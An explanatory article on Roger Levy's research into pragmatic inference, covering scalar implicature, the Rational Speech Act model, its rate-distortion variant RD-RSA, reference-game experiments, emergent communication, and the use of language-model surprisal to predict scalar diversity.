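# Roger Levy on language models and pragmatic inference

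## Unspoken alternatives and the Rational Speech Act model

Pragmatics is the branch of linguistics that studies how people mean and understand more than their words literally express. Roger Levy, a computational psycholinguist at MIT, works mostly on how listeners interpret sentences, building mathematical models and testing them against experiments. One line of his work on pragmatics studies how people balance effort and usefulness. Another uses language models to estimate what a speaker might have said instead. Both start from an old observation about the word "some".

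### From "some" to "not all"

Alice has marked an exam and tells Bob, "Some of the students passed." Bob will usually take her to mean that not all of them did. But her sentence would still be true if every student had passed, and she could add "indeed, all of them did" without contradicting herself, as Goodman and Frank (2016) point out in their review, *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference*. So "not all" isn't part of the literal meaning of "some". Bob infers it from the context and from what Alice is probably trying to do, which is called pragmatic inference. Linguists call it a scalar inference, or scalar implicature, when the listener infers from a weaker word that a stronger one on the same scale doesn't apply.

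Hu, Levy and colleagues (2023), in *Expectations over Unspoken Alternatives Predict Pragmatic Inferences*, set out the premises Bob needs: Alice generally tries to be informative, she knows the full results, and saying "all" would have been relevant and more informative. If she believed that all the students had passed, she would have said so. She did not, so she does not believe it, and because she knows the results, she must believe it is false.

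That last step depends entirely on what Alice knows. If she had marked only half the papers, her avoiding "all" would show only that she didn't know whether it was true. Fox and Katzir (2020), in *Notes on iterated rationality models of scalar implicatures*, discuss a case of partial knowledge, in which a speaker who has looked into exactly two of three envelopes says that one of the three contains a check. Listeners typically conclude that at least one envelope has a check in it and at most two do, since she hasn't looked into the third.

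The inference also depends on which alternatives Bob thinks Alice could have said. Studies of children give some reason to treat this as a separate factor. In one experiment that Goodman and Frank describe, most five-year-olds accepted "some of the horses jumped over the fence" when all three horses had jumped. Yet three-year-olds show signs of success in picture games where the competing descriptions are in plain view. This suggests that the older children's difficulty with "some" comes more from not knowing that "all" is a competing alternative than from the reasoning itself.

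### The symmetry problem

Bob cannot consider everything Alice might have said because, as Hu and colleagues note, the set is far too large to reason over. A worse problem is that doing so can lead to a contradiction. "All of the students passed" and "some but not all of the students passed" are both more informative than "some of the students passed". If Bob counts the "some but not all" sentence as an alternative, he can reason that Alice would have said it if it were true, and that it must be false because she didn't. Since some students did pass, he concludes that all of them did. But he can apply the same reasoning to the "all" sentence and conclude that not all of them did. People actually draw the second conclusion, but nothing in the premises favours it over the first.

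Linguists call this the symmetry problem, which Anthony Kroch raised in 1972. The dominant response is to restrict the alternatives. Roni Katzir, and later Katzir with Danny Fox, proposed that a sentence counts as an alternative only if it is no more complex than the one the speaker used. This rule allows "all" as an alternative to "some" but excludes "some but not all".

However, the restriction looks too strong for other sentences. In *Symmetry resolution and blocking* (2024), Schwarz and Wagner give the example of a parent who says, "To get a cookie, you must first eat an apple." A child who later learns of a further condition, such as not using the phone for an hour, can reasonably object, because the child had understood that there were no others, including ones that take many more words to state. Longer alternatives must therefore have figured in the inference. Schwarz and Wagner instead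 constrain the result of the inference, so that a sentence cannot take on a strengthened meaning that some equally simple sentence already expresses literally. "Some" can come to mean "some but not all", because every literal way to express that is longer, but it cannot come to mean "all", because the word "all" is just as short. They defend the same condition, combined with a role for context, in a journal article, *Resolving symmetry without constraining alternatives* (2026), so the question remains open more than fifty years after Kroch.

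### Speakers and listeners as equations

The Rational Speech Act (RSA) model, which Michael Frank and Noah Goodman introduced in 2012, expresses Bob's reasoning as arithmetic. It uses a measure of how unexpected something is, called surprisal, which language models can illustrate. A language model is a program, trained on a large body of text, that assigns a probability to each word that might come next. Suppose that after "The students passed the" it gives "exam" a probability of 0.5 and "salt" a probability of 0.001. The surprisal of a word is the negative logarithm of its probability. Using base-2 logarithms gives surprisal in bits, so "exam" has a surprisal of 1 bit and "salt" about 10. Entropy is the average surprisal of all the possibilities, weighted by their probabilities, and measures the uncertainty of the whole distribution. If only two words are possible and they are equally likely,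 the entropy is 1 bit, and it falls to about 0.47 bits if their probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1.

RSA applies the same measure to a listener's beliefs about what a speaker means. In the notation of Zaslavsky, Hu and Levy (2020), in *A Rate-Distortion view of human pragmatic reasoning*, a speaker has a meaning $m$ in mind and chooses an utterance $u$. The recursion starts with a literal listener, who rules out the meanings that would make the utterance false and does nothing else:

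$$L_0(m \mid u) \propto l(m,u)\,P(m)$$

Here $P(m)$ is how likely the meaning $m$ was before the utterance, and $l(m,u)$ is 1 if the utterance $u$ is true of that meaning and 0 if not. $\propto$ means "proportional to", so we compute the right-hand side for every meaning and then rescale the results to add up to 1.

A speaker who expects a listener $L$ values an utterance by its utility:

$$V_L(m,u) = \log L(m \mid u) - C(u)$$

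The first term is the negative of the surprisal that the intended meaning has for the listener (in natural logarithms), so utility rises as the listener becomes more confident of the right answer. $C(u)$ is the cost of the utterance, for instance its length. The speaker and the pragmatic listener at depth $t$ are then

$$S_t(u \mid m) \propto e^{\alpha V_{t-1}(m,u)}, \qquad L_t(m \mid u) \propto S_t(u \mid m)\,P(m)$$

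where $V_{t-1}$ is the utility of speaking to the listener of the previous round. The speaker favours useful utterances without always choosing the best one, and alpha ($\alpha$) sets how strongly. At alpha 0 usefulness carries no weight; as alpha grows she settles on the most useful utterance nearly every time. The pragmatic listener uses Bayes' rule to ask which meaning would best explain the speaker's choice.

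Zaslavsky and colleagues illustrate this with a reference game, in which a listener picks out the object that a speaker's word refers to. One of three faces has only a mustache, another has glasses and a mustache, and the third has a hat and glasses. The speaker may say only "hat", "glasses" or "mustache". Suppose all three faces are equally likely, there are no costs, alpha is 1, and the speaker says "glasses".

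On hearing "glasses", the literal listener assigns probability 0.5 to each of the two faces with glasses. At alpha 1 and no cost, the speaker chooses each word in proportion to the probability that this listener would give the right face after hearing it. For the face with the hat, "hat" scores 1 and "glasses" 0.5, so she says "glasses" a third of the time. For the face with glasses and a mustache, both available words score 0.5, so she says "glasses" half the time. The pragmatic listener who hears "glasses" therefore gives the glasses-and-mustache face a probability of $\frac{1/2}{1/2+1/3} = 0.6$.

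In the second round, "mustache" is a worse way to pick out the middle face, because a listener who hears it now favors the face with only a mustache. A speaker who means the middle face therefore says "glasses" more often, about 64% of the time, while a speaker who means the face with the hat says it only 29% of the time. The listener's probability that "glasses" refers to the middle face rises to about 0.69.

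| Word | Face | Literal listener | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "hat" | hat and glasses | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| "mustache" | mustache only | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| "glasses" | glasses and mustache | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.69 |

The listener's entropy after "glasses" falls slowly, from 1 bit to 0.97 and then 0.89. It falls faster with a higher alpha. At alpha 4, the listener assigns the middle face a probability of 0.89 after just the first round.

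People find the "glasses" version hard. In *Learning to Reason Pragmatically with Cognitive Limitations*, Vogel, Goméz Emilsson and colleagues (2014) gave 180 people online a single problem each with this structure, using boats, pizzas and other objects as well as faces. 95% chose correctly with the word corresponding to "hat", 77% with "mustache" and only 52% with "glasses". At alpha 1, a second round of reasoning brings the model closer to people's choices on "mustache" but further from them on "glasses". Only 65 people saw the "glasses" version, so the 52% has a standard error of about six percentage points. That makes it compatible with the model's prediction of 0.60 after one round, but hard to reconcile with 0.69 after two. Goodman and Frank call the wider evidence on deeper recursion mixed. In one more complex task, about 15% of participants showed signs of it.

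### What cost does for "some"

The same equations yield the scalar inference. Suppose two situations are equally likely, one where all the students passed and one where some but not all did, and Alice chooses between "some" and "all". When she says "some", the literal listener gives "not all" a probability of 0.5. With alpha at 1, the pragmatic listener gives it 0.75 at the first depth and 0.83 at the second.

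If "some but not all" is added as a third option at no extra cost, the inference disappears. Each situation then has one utterance that identifies it perfectly, so "some" is equally poor evidence for both, and the listener's probability for "not all" stays at 0.5 at every depth. This is the symmetry problem. Bergen, Levy and Goodman (2016), in *Pragmatic reasoning through semantic inference*, use the cost term to break the symmetry, assuming that longer utterances cost more. If each of the three extra words in "some but not all" costs one unit, a speaker who means "not all" will usually just say "some", and the listener's probability for "not all" rises back to 0.73. The longer phrase remains in the set of alternatives but has little influence.

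This answer is attractive because it replaces a yes-or-no rule about alternatives with a matter of degree. As with Schwarz and Wagner's condition, "some" fails to mean "all" because a short word for "all" is available. Bergen and colleagues choose the alternatives case by case in their examples, and they regard the results as suggestive but not decisive evidence that a theory could admit every grammatical sentence as an alternative.

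Fox and Katzir do not think any of this favours RSA. Many theories predict the step from "some" to "not all", including the one they prefer, in which the grammar supplies a silent counterpart of "only". They accept that listeners draw the inference more often when the speaker is likely to know and care about the stronger statement, but they argue that every major theory predicts this. Probability could affect which alternatives a listener considers while logic still determines the inference. If they are right, a correlation between inferences and expectations is not enough to distinguish the theories, and evidence for RSA has to come from harder cases.

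### Uncertain word meanings

Bergen, Levy and Goodman studied such cases, particularly pairs of utterances with the same literal meaning. For example, "John has the ability to finish the homework" hints that he will not finish it, while "John can finish the homework" does not. Similarly, "some or all of the students passed" is true in the same circumstances as "some of the students passed", but it lacks the "not all" inference and suggests that the speaker does not know whether all of them passed.

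Bergen and colleagues prove that basic RSA, at any depth of recursion, cannot give different interpretations to two utterances that differ in length but have the same literal meaning. The literal listener treats the two alike. The speaker uses the longer one less often, but by the same factor whatever she means, so that factor cancels out when the listener compares meanings.

Earlier evidence on "some or all" came from linguists' own judgments, so the researchers also ran a brief experiment. Participants read about Laura, who had received ten letters and might not have had time to look inside them all. Significantly fewer participants concluded that she had looked inside all ten when she said "some or all" of the letters had checks inside than when she said "some".

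Their solution is to make the listener uncertain about what the speaker's words mean. "Some" might have its ordinary literal meaning, or it might have narrowed to "some but not all", or even to "all". The listener works out what a speaker would say under each possible dictionary and averages over them. In one dictionary, "some" has narrowed to "some but not all", while "some or all" keeps its literal meaning. A speaker who knows that not all passed uses "some", but a speaker who does not know the full result has to use the longer phrase. In the opposite dictionary, the longer phrase has narrowed and "some" keeps its literal meaning, so both speakers use "some". Averaging over the dictionaries, the listener therefore associates the longer phrase with a speaker who does not know, and further rounds of reasoning strengthen the association.

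A further version lets the meanings of single words vary, rather than those of whole sentences. It explains why someone who calls the springs at a resort "warm or scalding" seems to mean that they are never hot. These extensions abandon the clear separation in earlier theories, where semantics fixes the literal meaning first and pragmatics works from there.

In later work on RSA, Levy, Noga Zaslavsky and Jennifer Hu asked what the exchange between speaker and listener optimises, which led to a variant called RD-RSA. Levy and Hu also worked with Judith Degen and Sebastian Schuster, using language models to estimate listeners' expectations about alternatives. *On the Same Wavelength?* (2025), which Levy wrote with Linlu Qiu, Cedegao Zhang, Joshua Tenenbaum and Yoon Kim, tests the pragmatic reasoning of language models themselves.

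## Pragmatic reasoning as a trade-off between effort and usefulness

In RSA, the speaker and listener adjust to each other for as many rounds as the modeller likes. In 2020, Zaslavsky and colleagues found that this procedure maximises a quantity other than expected utility, which is the average of $V$ over everything the speaker might mean and say. Deeper reasoning does not always improve expected utility, even though the speaker favours useful utterances in every round. Other researchers had conjectured from simulations that it does.

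### What the recursion maximises

The quantity is

$$G_\alpha[S,L] = H_S(U \mid M) + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_S[V_L]$$

The first term of $G$ is the conditional entropy of the speaker's words, which measures how unpredictable her choice of word remains once you know what she means. It is zero if she has one fixed word for each meaning, and highest if she picks words at random. Zaslavsky and colleagues interpret high entropy as low effort because, they argue, finding exactly the right word is demanding and talking at random is not. The second term is expected utility, weighted by alpha. Maximising $G$ is then a version of the principle of least effort, which the linguist George Zipf proposed in 1949.

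The proof treats the two participants in turn. Hold the listener fixed and look for the speaker who makes $G$ as large as possible. $G$ is concave in her probabilities, so it is enough to set its derivative to zero, subject to the probabilities for each meaning adding up to 1. This gives

$$-\log S(u \mid m) - 1 + \alpha V_L(m,u) = \text{a constant for each } m$$

and therefore $S(u \mid m) \propto e^{\alpha V_L(m,u)}$, which is exactly the RSA speaker. Now hold the speaker fixed. Her entropy does not depend on the listener, so the only thing left to improve is the average of $\log L(m \mid u)$. That average is highest when the listener's beliefs match the true probabilities of the meanings given the word, which is what Bayes' rule delivers. Each participant's move is thus the best available reply as measured by $G$, and $G$ can never go down. In the game with the three faces, at alpha 1,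 it starts at −0.096 for the first speaker and the literal listener, rises to −0.062 when the listener updates and to −0.046 when the speaker does.

$G$ has an upper limit, so its value must eventually settle, though not necessarily at its maximum, because $G$ is not concave in both participants at once.

Expected utility can still fall. The listener's move can only raise it, but the speaker maximises a weighted sum of utility and entropy, and may give up some utility to gain entropy. Suppose there are two equally likely meanings and two words that take no effort to produce. Each word favours a different meaning, to which the listener initially assigns odds of 9 to 1. A full round of RSA raises those odds to the power alpha. If alpha is 1.2, the odds rise to about 14 after one round and 24 after two, so the pair understand each other better. If alpha is 0.9, they fall to about 7.2 and then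 5.9, and keep approaching even odds.

Zaslavsky and colleagues found the same split in simulations with three meanings and three words, using a graded version of the faces example in which every word applies at least slightly to every face. $G$ rose throughout at both values of alpha, while expected utility rose at 1.2 and fell at 0.9. They suspect that nobody had noticed the fall in utility because simulations usually begin with a speaker whose word choices are nearly as random as the literal meanings allow, and utility cannot fall if the speaker starts at that maximum.

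In the two-word case, extra rounds of reasoning have an effect in the same direction as raising alpha when alpha is above 1, but they make the speaker vaguer when alpha is below 1. This also challenges the common view that extra rounds can substitute for a higher alpha.

### The step to rate-distortion theory

It is odd to treat random speech as easy, and an older theory measures effort differently. Rate-distortion theory, which Claude Shannon founded in the 1940s and 1950s, deals with lossy compression, such as shrinking a photograph's file by discarding some detail. It describes how little information a sender can transmit while keeping the receiver's errors tolerable. In Zaslavsky and colleagues' application, the speaker compresses meanings into words and the listener reconstructs them.

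The amount transmitted is the mutual information between meanings and utterances:

$$I(M;U) = H(U) - H(U \mid M)$$

Here $H(U)$ is the entropy of the speaker's words overall, before you know what she means. The difference is how much learning her meaning would reduce your uncertainty about her word, which always equals how much hearing the word reduces your uncertainty about her meaning. The speaker and listener should then minimise

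$$F_\alpha[S,L] = I(M;U) - \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_S[V_L]$$

Substituting the definition of mutual information gives $F = H(U) - G$, so the two principles differ only in $H(U)$, which measures the overall variety of the speaker's words. A pair who maximise $G$ are minimising $F$ while also increasing this variety, whereas a pair following RD-RSA only minimise $F$.

The listener in RD-RSA still uses Bayes' rule. The speaker changes slightly:

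$$S_t(u \mid m) \propto S_{t-1}(u)\,e^{\alpha V_{t-1}(m,u)}, \qquad S_t(u) = \sum_m S_t(u \mid m)\,P(m)$$

The speaker now weights each utterance by $S_{t-1}(u)$, how often she used it across all meanings in the previous round. In ordinary RSA, the modeller would fix a cost for rare words beforehand, but RD-RSA recalculates this weight in every round of reasoning. If a word becomes less useful in a particular game, the speaker uses it less, which lowers its weight in the next round.

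### Why alpha 1 is a turning point

Suppose there are three equally likely meanings and three words, that words have no costs, and that any word could at a stretch apply to any meaning. At one extreme, the speaker chooses words without regard to her meaning, and the listener guesses correctly with probability one third. At the other, she uses a different word for each meaning, and the listener is always right. With natural logarithms, information is measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits), and $\log 3$ is about 1.10 nats.

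| Way of talking | Mutual information | Expected utility | $F$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words unrelated to meanings | 0 | −1.10 | 1.10 × alpha |
| One word per meaning | 1.10 | 0 | 1.10 |

A lower $F$ is better, which favors conveying nothing when alpha is below 1 and everything when alpha is above 1. Zaslavsky and colleagues prove that no option in between does better than both. RSA has the same turning point, but the models differ when alpha is exactly 1. At that value, every stable state of RD-RSA has the same $F$, so the speaker and listener have no reason to move from one to another.

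The meanings of real words limit this. Nobody can truthfully use "hat" for a face with only a mustache, so in the original faces game even a speaker with a low alpha conveys some information. Both models then converge on partly informative speech. Utterance costs add a further complication, and the analysis of them is only preliminary.

### Calling everyone "friend"

The difference between $F$ and $G$ matters most when the speaker can use a word that is true of every option. Zaslavsky and colleagues add such a word, "friend", to the three words in the faces game. If a speaker always says "friend", her choice of words has no entropy, so her effort is the greatest possible by RSA's measure. By RD-RSA's measure, her effort is zero because she transmits no information.

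At alpha 0.5, effort matters a lot, so the RD-RSA speaker says "friend" every time. The RSA speaker spreads her choices almost evenly over the words that are true of each face. Choosing exactly evenly scores 0.58 on $G$, where higher is better, while always saying "friend" scores −0.55. On $F$, where lower is better, always saying "friend" does better, scoring 0.55 against 0.72 for the even mixture.

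The bias toward random speech persists even at alpha 3, where usefulness dominates. The RSA speaker uses a separate word for each of two faces and alternates between "friend" and a specific word for the third. This never confuses the listener, because the speaker uses "friend" for only one face, but it adds entropy, which RSA rewards. RD-RSA also allows this behaviour, but gives the same score to a speaker with one word per face.

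RD-RSA seems closer to how a lazy speaker would talk. But that is an intuition about how people speak, and in the experiments that compare the two models, people are listeners.

### Tests on human listeners

RSA and RD-RSA fit the data that Vogel and colleagues collected with the faces and similar objects about equally well. The correlation between predicted and actual choices reaches 0.98 for RSA, at alpha 0.9 and one round of reasoning, and 0.97 for RD-RSA, at alpha 1.2 and five rounds. People seem to carry out fewer than five rounds, but each round of RD-RSA changes little when alpha is so close to 1. High correlations are also easy to reach in this game, because a listener is described by only nine probabilities, and the literal meanings alone put four of them at or near zero.

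Researchers needed games for which the models make different predictions. In *Teasing apart models of pragmatics using optimal reference game design*, Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2022) searched by computer through every suitable game with four words and four objects. They generated choices from one model, fitted a rival model to those choices as closely as possible, and then swapped the models' roles. They prioritized games in which even the best-fitting rival ranked the objects differently.

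They compared RSA and RD-RSA with two other theories. In the grammatical theory, which Fox and Katzir favour, sentences contain a silent "only". Iterated best response resembles RSA, except that the speaker and listener always choose the best option instead of just being more likely to choose it.

Participants saw four trays of everyday objects and read that a man called Bob had described one tray with a single word, such as "ball". Each participant chose a tray once. A separate group chose a tray without being able to hear Bob's word, which measured how attractive each tray was regardless of the word.

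The first experiment compared the grammatical theory with three models that include a reasoning speaker. One tray held a ball and one other object, and another held all four kinds of object, including an apple that appeared on no other tray. Bob could have picked out the full tray by saying "apple", so the three models favour the two-object tray. The grammatical theory gives no reason to prefer either tray, because "only a ball" is false of both, and the researchers treated this as a prediction of an even split. Of 111 listeners, 71.2% chose the two-object tray and 24.3% chose the full one. RSA and RD-RSA both reached a correlation of 0.998, compared with 0.946 for iterated best response and 0.807 for the grammatical theory.

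This counts against the grammatical theory only if the theory has to explain the whole choice. A defender could say that grammar doesn't determine the choice here, and that people rely on something else when an experimenter makes them choose.

In the second experiment, RSA and RD-RSA made opposite predictions. One tray held a ball and an apple, and another held a ball and two other objects. Again only one tray had an apple, but this time it was the smaller one. RSA's listener reasons that Bob would have said "apple" if he had meant that tray, so it leans toward the tray with three objects, giving it a probability of 0.54 at alpha 1. RD-RSA's listener takes into account that "ball" is the more common word overall and gives the smaller tray 0.60. (Zhou and colleagues write that the listener becomes more confident that "ball" describes R3, the tray with three objects, but this looks like a misprint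 for R4, since the model predicts the opposite preference.) Of 119 listeners, 71.4% chose the smaller tray and 22.7% the one with three objects.

| Model | Best correlation, first experiment | Best correlation, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| RD-RSA | 0.998 (alpha 2.4) | 1.000 (alpha 0.05) |
| RSA | 0.998 (alpha 1.4) | 0.933 (alpha 0.01) |
| Iterated best response | 0.946 | 0.958 |
| Grammatical theory | 0.807 | not compared |

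*All at one round of reasoning.*

In the second experiment, people's choices differ significantly from the predictions of both RSA and iterated best response at any alpha, with one or two rounds, but not from those of RD-RSA when alpha is between 0.01 and 0.9 with one round or between 0.03 and 0.95 with two. *Empirical Support for a Rate-Distortion Account of Pragmatic Reasoning*, a 2021 poster that compared only RSA and RD-RSA, also found a clear advantage for RD-RSA in a game designed to distinguish the two.

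The direction of people's choices is evidence against RSA at the alpha values researchers normally assume. The correlations are much weaker evidence, because each covers only four trays, two of which have no ball. For example, iterated best response predicts that everyone will choose the smaller tray. More than a quarter of people did not, yet its correlation is still 0.958.

The best-fitting alphas are a bigger problem for the theory. Near alpha 0, an RD-RSA speaker ignores the listener and uses the true words in proportion to how common they are overall. That speaker would say "ball" about 62% of the time for the smaller tray and 24% for the other, so a listener should give the smaller tray a probability of about 0.72, which almost exactly matches what people did. This supports the frequency weight in RD-RSA but gives little support to the idea that speakers balance effort against usefulness.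 The problem is somewhat smaller at two rounds, where RD-RSA fits about equally well for a range of alphas up to 1, while RSA still needs an alpha near 0.

Each experiment also tests only one word in one display. In both, about 71% of people chose a tray with two objects over a fuller one, but the same result would appear if people simply preferred the tray with the fewest objects besides the ball. Ruling that out would take many more games, including some where RD-RSA predicts a preference for the fuller tray.

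### Coding or inference

An older objection applies to any use of information theory in pragmatics. Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson argued in their 1986 book *Relevance* that sentences underdetermine the thoughts people use them to convey, and that the gap is "filled not by more coding, but by inference". If they are right, a theory of efficient codes seems to address the coding in communication but not the inference that pragmatics studies.

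Zaslavsky and colleagues reply that rate-distortion theory belongs to statistical inference as much as to coding. The RD-RSA listener, like the one in RSA, infers the meaning rather than looking it up in a codebook. This answers the objection that information theory leaves no room for inference. A broader objection remains, because the modeller still supplies the list of possible meanings, while Sperber and Wilson's listener often has to come up with the candidate thoughts as well as choose among them.

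### Training artificial agents

If pragmatic reasoning maximises a known quantity, a program can learn to reason pragmatically by maximising that quantity, without imitating human conversations. Hu, Levy and Zaslavsky (2021), in *Scalable pragmatic communication via self-supervision*, tried this on a game in which a speaker describes one of three coloured squares and a listener must pick it out. They first trained a neural network on human descriptions of single colours, without the other two squares as context. Then, for each new trio, the agents adjusted their behaviour in nine small steps that increased $G$.

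Given human descriptions, the untuned listener chose the right square 83.4% of the time and the tuned one 87.4%. Ordinary RSA did about as well as the tuned listener, at 87.3%, but its exact calculations become impractical in large domains. A listener trained to imitate people's behaviour in context scored 85.7%, significantly worse than the tuned listener and ordinary RSA, neither of which had seen such data.

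The pragmatic speakers did less well, all matching people's wording less often than the untuned speaker did. In one case a person called a square "gray" where the RSA speaker chose "blue", apparently because "blue" distinguished it better from the other two. Optimising for usefulness can evidently make a speaker's wording less like ordinary usage. The agents also optimised $G$ rather than $F$, so their success isn't evidence of whether RD-RSA is the better theory.

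In later work with Levy and Zaslavsky, agents are given no vocabulary and have to invent their own signals. In *Towards Human-Like Emergent Communication via Utility, Informativeness, and Complexity*, Tucker, Shah and colleagues (2025) reward agents for utility and informativeness and penalise them for complexity. Utility is success at the task. Informativeness is how accurately the listener can reconstruct what the speaker saw, whether or not the task requires it. Complexity is again mutual information, here between what the speaker has in mind and the signal.

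They tried this in three settings:

- In a colour game, raising the penalty on complexity took the agents from fine distinctions to as few as five signals. Along the way their systems covered the range of complexity found in the colour vocabularies of 110 human societies.
- With photographs of objects, more weight on informativeness helped agents communicate about kinds of object that they had never seen in training. Their signals resembled English word meanings most when they were about as informative as English speakers' names, and less when they were more so.
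- In a navigation task, a speaker who could see a target guided a listener who could not. Rewarding informativeness made the agents learn faster, and penalising complexity made them divide the map into larger regions.

These experiments are mostly about how vocabularies form. In the colour and photograph games, the speaker never sees the competing option, so she cannot tailor her signal to it.

Gualdoni, Tucker and colleagues (2024) bring that context back in *Bridging semantics and pragmatics in information-theoretic emergent communication*. They trained 270 pairs of agents on two objects at a time from the same photograph, such as two baseball players, and both agents saw both objects. They then tested the signals without context and compared them with the names that English speakers had given, which the agents never saw in training.

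| What the training rewarded | Correct choices | Mismatch with English (0 to 1) | Difference from English vocabulary size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility only | 95% | 0.84 | 559 |
| Informativeness only | 83% | 0.60 | 1,687 |
| Low complexity only | 58% | 0.99 | 381 |
| Best match to English | 72% | 0.55 | 22 |

Agents optimized only for the task performed it very well, but their signals were little use for describing an object on its own. The best match to English gave informativeness a weight of 0.98, complexity 0.015 and utility 0.005. The three terms are on different scales, so these weights don't measure each term's share of influence, but Gualdoni and colleagues also conclude that informativeness was the main driver. Adding complexity and utility improved the match with English only from 0.60 to 0.55 (lower is better). Their main effect was to reduce the vocabulary to a human size.

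## Estimating unspoken alternatives with language models

People draw inferences like the one from "some" to "not all" much more often for some pairs of weaker and stronger words than for others, though the same reasoning should work equally well for every pair. In a 2016 experiment by Bob van Tiel and colleagues, every participant took "sometimes" to mean "not always", but only 4% took "ugly" to mean "not hideous". The share of people who draw a given scalar inference is its inference rate, and linguists call the spread of rates across word pairs scalar diversity. In *What could have been said?*, Ronai and Xiang found a similar spread across 60 pairs, from 2.5% for "tired" and "exhausted" to 95% for "partially" and "completely", with an average of 39%.

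In both experiments, participants read a short statement, such as John saying "This student is intelligent", and answered yes or no when asked whether they would conclude that, according to John, she is not brilliant. "Brilliant" is the strong scalemate, the stronger word of the pair.

Inferences from a single word also vary with the sentence. In a 2015 study, Judith Degen took 1,363 sentences with "some" from recorded telephone conversations and made a second version of each by adding "but not all" after "some". Participants rated how similar the two versions were, from 1 to 7. If the speaker already meant "not all", adding the words should change the meaning little. Participants thought the addition changed "I like some country music" only a little, but greatly changed a sentence about what would help others "to appreciate some of the things that we have here".

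Explanations for variation between scales don't carry over easily to variation between sentences that use the same scale, or the reverse. "Always" is the end of its scale, unlike "hideous", which helps explain their different rates, but it doesn't explain the variation among Degen's sentences, which all have "all" as the strong scalemate. Degen found that people infer "not all" more readily when the phrase with "some" is the subject of the sentence, but this may not apply to other scales. Hu and colleagues looked for a single explanation of both kinds of variation.

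### Expecting the stronger word

If Alice says that a movie was good, Bob may think that she could have called it amazing, but he is less likely to think that she was considering "funny". He should therefore be more likely to conclude that the movie wasn't amazing than that it wasn't funny. Hu and colleagues predict that listeners will draw such inferences more often when they more strongly expect the strong scalemate, such as "amazing", as an alternative. The usual answer to the symmetry problem is a fixed restriction on alternatives, which Hu and colleagues replace with probabilities that depend on context.

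One way to add this to RSA is to make the listener uncertain about which alternatives the speaker considered. They mention this approach but do not test it. In the exam example, with alpha at 1 and one round of reasoning, Bob gives "not all" a probability of 0.75 if he is sure that Alice considered "all". If he is sure that she didn't, "some" is no evidence either way, so the probability stays at 0.5. If he thinks there is a 90% chance that she considered it, he takes a weighted average of the two and gets 0.725. If he thinks the chance is 20%, he gets 0.55.

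To estimate these expectations, Hu and colleagues put each sentence into the frame "X, but not Y", which writers often use to contrast a weaker word with a stronger one. For "The elephant is big", they record the surprisal that a language model assigns to "enormous" after "The elephant is big, but not". Including the weaker word narrows the likely continuations. The next word after "The soup is" could describe taste or size, but after "The soup is warm, but not" it probably describes temperature.

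They used GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, for the comparisons between scales. Degen's sentences often continue after "some, but not all", so for those they used BERT, a Google model that fills a gap using the words on both sides.

### Words and concepts

The strong scalemate tested in the experiment is not always the most probable one. Among the candidates to follow "big, but not", GPT-2 gives the highest probability to "huge", but the experiment asked about "enormous". For "hard", the most probable candidate is "impossible", but the experiment asked about "unsolvable". If listeners reason about particular words, the low probability of "enormous" should weaken the inference from "big" to "not enormous". But if they reason about a concept like "very big", which either word could express, the high probability of "huge" should support that inference.

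Linguists disagree about whether alternatives are words or concepts, so Hu and colleagues tested both. Their concept measure averages the probabilities of many candidate words, giving more weight to those closer in meaning to the strong scalemate:

$$-\log\left(\frac{\sum_{a\in A}P(a)\,\mathrm{sim}(a,s)}{\sum_{a\in A}\mathrm{sim}(a,s)}\right)$$

Here $s$ is the strong scalemate, $A$ is the set of candidates, and $P(a)$ is the probability the model gives to candidate $a$ in the position of $Y$. The similarity $\mathrm{sim}(a,s)$ comes from GloVe, a method that represents each word as a list of numbers based on the words that occur near it in text. The similarity is 1 for identical words and near 0 for unrelated ones.

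Suppose that after "The elephant is big, but not" there are only three candidates, with these invented numbers:

| Candidate | Probability | Similarity to "enormous" | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| huge | 0.10 | 0.8 | 0.080 |
| enormous | 0.005 | 1 | 0.005 |
| red | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.004 |

The surprisal of the word "enormous" is $-\log 0.005$, or about 5.3 nats. For the concept, the products add up to 0.089 and the similarities to 2. The weighted average probability is therefore 0.0445, which gives a surprisal of about 3.1 nats. The concept has a lower surprisal than the word almost entirely because of "huge".

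In the real analysis, the candidates for "some" were eight quantifiers, including "most", "many" and "all". For the other scales, the candidates were up to 1,000 common words of the same part of speech.

### What surprisal predicts

For "some", both measures correlate with people's ratings in the expected direction, at −0.40 for the word and −0.43 for the concept, which means they account for 16% and 19% of the variance. When Hu and colleagues put both measures into a regression with six features from Degen's study, such as sentence length and whether "some" was in the subject, only the concept measure improved the prediction.

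Some of the correlation could reflect how well "but not all" fits the sentence, because the frame and the rating task both use that phrase. Where it sounds awkward, people may rate the two versions as less similar for that reason alone, and BERT may also give "all" a lower probability.

The comparison between scales avoids this problem because participants answered a question instead of judging an inserted phrase. It draws on four datasets and uses probabilities from GPT-2.

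| Dataset | Scales | Does word surprisal predict rates? | Correlation with concept surprisal | Variance explained by concept surprisal | p-value of concept surprisal in joint regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ronai and Xiang, 2022 | 57 | yes (−0.36) | −0.40 | 16% | 0.065 |
| Pankratz and van Tiel, 2021 | 50 | no | −0.34 | 12% | 0.036 |
| Gotzner and colleagues, 2018 | 67 | no | −0.42 | 17% | 0.0005 |
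| van Tiel and colleagues, 2016 | 39 | no | −0.17 | 3% | 0.291 |

The main evidence that listeners reason about concepts is that concept surprisal predicts inference rates in three datasets, while word surprisal does so in only one. The evidence is weaker when both measures are included in the same regression, where concept surprisal is significant at the 0.05 level in only two datasets. It falls just short of significance in Ronai and Xiang's data, and Hu and colleagues explain that the two measures are too closely correlated there to separate. The datasets also overlap, since their 213 entries cover only 148 different scales, so the three positive results are not fully independent.

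Even where concept surprisal predicts differences between scales, it leaves 83% to 88% of the variance unexplained. Earlier predictors did no better on their own. Ronai and Xiang report that in van Tiel and colleagues' study, the difference in meaning between the two words accounted for 3% of the variance, and whether the stronger word marked an endpoint accounted for 10%.

### Surprisal or entropy

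An earlier paper used the same frame and reached an apparently different conclusion. In *Predicting scalar diversity with context-driven uncertainty over alternatives* (2022), Hu, Levy and Schuster took the 32 adjective scales in van Tiel and colleagues' data and generated 100 completions of each sentence with T5, another Google model. They measured the surprisal of the strong scalemate and the entropy of the completions.

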